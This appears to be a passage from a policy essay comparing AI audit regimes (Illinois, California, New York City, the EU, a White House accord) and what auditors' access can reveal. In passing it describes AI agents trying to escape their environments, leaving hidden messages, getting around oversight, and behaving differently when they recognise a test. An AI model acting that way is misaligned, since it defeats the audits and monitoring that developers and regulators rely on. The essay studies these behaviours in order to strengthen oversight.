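Re-measurement is harder to copy in AI audits. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the two readings, but an AI auditor may have to decide whether a developer followed its own safety policy, and two competent people could disagree about that. A second team could still repeat some parts of the work, such as rerunning a safety test on a saved copy of the same model version or drawing a fresh random sample of an agent's logs to check the auditor's counts. METR and Redwood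 did something similar when they traced random messages back to OpenAI's transcripts.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the first year of the trial, while few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Random assignment would add little if there were only three candidates. But the trial's benefit came largely from preventing factories from choosing or dismissing their auditors, and an official could do the same by assigning auditors from a short list.

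The factories cleaned up because they expected the board to act on the audit reports. Even an honest AI audit may change nothing if the agency that receives it lacks the power or staff to act on it.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for race and sex bias within the year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer picks and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat.

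The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign in US discrimination cases, though the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. One possible explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer expecting a bad result can conclude that its managers make the real decisions.

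The silence of the remaining 373 employers could mean that they used no such software, thought theirs was exempt, or were hiding something, so the researchers could not say how many had broken the law. Dye's model of disclosure describes the same difficulty.

The city could have investigated, but it relied mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, about three quarters of the calls about the law were misdirected. The department had checked 32 employers and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same employers. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because a candidate who never gets a notice is unlikely to know that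 software rejected them.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires developers to register from January 2027, and the state publishes a list of registered developers. This avoids one of New York City's problems because outsiders will know which companies must be audited, apart from any that wrongly fail to register.

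The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits from 2028 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied with that section of the Act. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including models that get around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine a decision like OpenAI's to let its hacking test continue on 27 June, but only if the company's framework covered such decisions, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

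The audit does not directly cover the section on reporting incidents to the state. An auditor would probably mention an unreported incident that showed the company had not followed its own procedures, but has no instruction to look for one. Developers will also have to report incidents within 72 hours, under the same four triggers as in California.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs staff or contractors with expertise in the safety of these models. Unlike Gujarat's old system, the Act does not license auditors or limit how many years one may serve the same client, and nobody re-checks their work.

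The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. These materials should also include test results and internal messages about them. It is less clear whether "materials" covers running the model or interviewing staff. Nothing in the Act overrides legal privilege.

A developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid copying or even taking notes. This protects trade secrets but makes the audit less useful as a later source of evidence. An auditor's working papers could be a second copy of the evidence outside the company's control, like the one the Miami plaintiffs used against Tesla, but an auditor who cannot keep notes has little for a state attorney general to subpoena.

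The report must include any material failures to comply, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, and an account of what information the auditor reviewed, from which a careful reader could learn what the auditor did not see. The developer receives the full report and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. On request, the state gets access to the report "with redactions". The Act also keeps any unredacted copy in the state's possession out of public records, so the legislators seem to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain one, perhaps by subpoena.

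A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for obstructing an auditor, but the attorney general could argue that an audit done without the necessary records doesn't meet the law's requirements. A developer that lied to its auditor about following its framework would probably break a separate ban on materially false statements, but withholding a file would be harder to punish.

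Lawmakers added or clarified several of these provisions late in the process. Rewind 93.5, an Illinois radio station, reports that amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The amendments also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028.

### California leaves the choice to developers

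On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

The audited company may pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the client's control. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity. The law gives auditors no access rights. Auditors must report their methods and funding to the state every year, but not what they found at any particular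 company.

A developer might still want an audit, because SB 813 makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The developer could show the jury that it had asked experts to check its work, but the audit would also create a document that an injured person's lawyers could demand in discovery. A developer confident of a good result has more reason to take that risk than one that suspects a problem. Juries would have to decide what a missing audit means, and the law does not tell them to hold it against the company.

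The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling covered audits in California, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Illinois could use the register to check whether another state had found problems with an auditor.

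Auditors may not accept or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a client they hoped to work for. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law's official digest mentions no duty to publish it. A July 2025 version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, let auditors disclose a client's confidential information in response to a subpoena or a regulator's inquiry, but the digest of the final law does not mention this permission. A court order would normally override a confidentiality clause anyway, but without the permission an auditor might be afraid to answer a regulator's informal question.

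### Europe's platform audits and the White House accord

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of these are social networks, shops and search engines, but OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature.

The platform picks and pays the auditor here too, though under tighter conditions. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must agree not to for 12 months afterwards, and cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the firm access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor must state in its report anything it could not examine and explain why.

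The European Commission and a national regulator receive the full report. Within three months, the public gets a version from which the platform can remove confidential information. A platform that obstructs its auditor breaks the Act, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European system therefore gives auditors the strongest rights of access and officials the most information, even though the platform decides whether to hire the auditor again.

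The voluntary accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 requires much less. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Since it creates no body with legal power to appoint auditors or demand records, each company will presumably choose its own auditor and decide what to show it.

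| | Who picks and pays | What the company must open | Who reads the report | Penalty for obstructing the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | "Reasonably necessary" materials, possibly on site and without notes | The developer in full, the state and public with redactions | None named, but up to $1 million for having no audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client, if it wants an audit | Whatever the client agrees to | The client | None |
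| Digital Services Act | The platform | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | Depends on the developer | None in law |

### What each level of access can reveal

The rules in the table leave much of an auditor's access to be negotiated in its contract with the client, and the terms they agree on strongly affect what the auditor can discover.

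An auditor who can only query a model can find common faults but will often miss rare ones. Suppose an agent tries to break out of its environment in one run out of 10,000. An auditor who tests it 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen at all. The developer's logs of a million similar runs would contain about 100 cases.

The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Similarly, factories in Gujarat could switch on their filters for the day of an audit, because auditors arranged their visits in advance.

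Logs record what a model did in normal operation, so they are a good check on the results of staged tests. The auditor still has to test whether the logs are complete.

An auditor with the model's weights can look for abilities and habits that ordinary questions do not bring out. For example, it can retrain a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what the copy can do. It can also look inside the model for signs that the model has recognised a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. An outsider who could only question the model could not have done this experiment.

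Auditors still need internal messages, meeting notes and interviews. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that access to a developer's documents, code, data and internal test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access, helps auditors design better tests as well as check the company's claims. For example, an auditor who learns that staff saw an agent leaving messages on a server in May knows to look for such messages in June.

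*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, combines these questions into a scale. Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, now runs a non-profit that promotes AI audits. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels express how much confidence a reader should have in an audit. They run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Fortune (2026) describes the lowest level as similar to the limited-access outside testing that developers already commission.

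The scale's main use is to stop companies from describing very different examinations in the same way. Without it, a developer could truthfully announce that it had passed an "independent audit" after a two-week test of one model or a year-long examination of its security and decision-making. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2, which involves more access and less reliance on the company's word, as the next goal for the most advanced. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including its internal use of models.

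The Illinois audit has that wider scope, but its level of assurance will depend on how auditors and developers interpret "reasonably necessary". An auditor that spends two weeks reviewing policies and selected test results will struggle to provide more than AAL-1 assurance. The Act does not require auditors to state a level, although the report's methodology section should let an expert estimate one.

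### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Annual auditors examine events after they have happened. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

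Both promises remain largely unfulfilled. No evaluator embedded at either company is known to have published findings. The closest thing OpenAI has delivered is the review by METR and Redwood, which came before the pledge. To judge whether the companies have kept their word, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, who pays them, which systems they can search without asking, whether they can publish without permission, and whether a developer can remove them.

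Banking supervision shows why the right to search matters more than being on site. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of derivatives while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted the portfolio's results from its routine reports to the examiners. They were relying on what the bank chose to send them.

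An AI evaluator could avoid the same problem by having direct, read-only access to the alerts and logs that the company's security staff use. An evaluator who had to request files might never have learned of OpenAI's 27 June alert.

### Secrets, cost and auditors who depend on their clients

Developers object that auditors could leak trade secrets or expose dangerous information, such as a transcript showing how an agent escaped. An auditor who holds a model's weights also gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Having auditors work on the developer's premises and computers, as Illinois allows, mostly answers this objection. It also means losing an independent record, but requiring the developer to preserve a sealed copy of everything the auditor looked at could reduce that problem. Illinois requires developers to keep the full report for as long as a model is on the market plus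 five years, but does not require them to keep the records behind it.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies this large. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models during its review, according to an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Staff time would add considerably to that, but $400,000 is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. The trial in Gujarat suggests that audits that are too cheap are a greater concern. If a developer reports paying less for an audit than it would cost to read a reasonable sample of its logs, the auditor probably did not read such a sample.

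METR relied on free use of OpenAI's own model, which also raises a question about its independence. A law could require the developer to pay for the auditor's computing without letting the developer choose whose model the auditor uses.

The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, it argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register of auditors could lend credibility to poor ones. A supporter replied that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create the same confidence in AI. Both have a point. An auditor can check a bank balance against the bank's records, but there is no equally settled way to check whether a model is safe. Even without one, an auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it claimed to run,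 or whether its staff followed the company's rules for stopping a test.

Financial auditing also shows the risk of capture, in which auditors adopt the interests of the companies that pay them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress created a board to oversee auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves others to judge it, but the comparison holds only if the auditor is willing to lose the client.

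Illinois already has part of what a stronger system would need, because the Act makes each large developer pay the state a share of the cost of running the law. With an amendment, the same fee could pay for the audits, and the state could assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The state could also pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests and log searches. Because there are so few developers, the state would have to watch for auditors who also sell them other services, and it might occasionally have to assign an auditor that a developer considers too close to a competitor. The developer could object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but could not choose the replacement.
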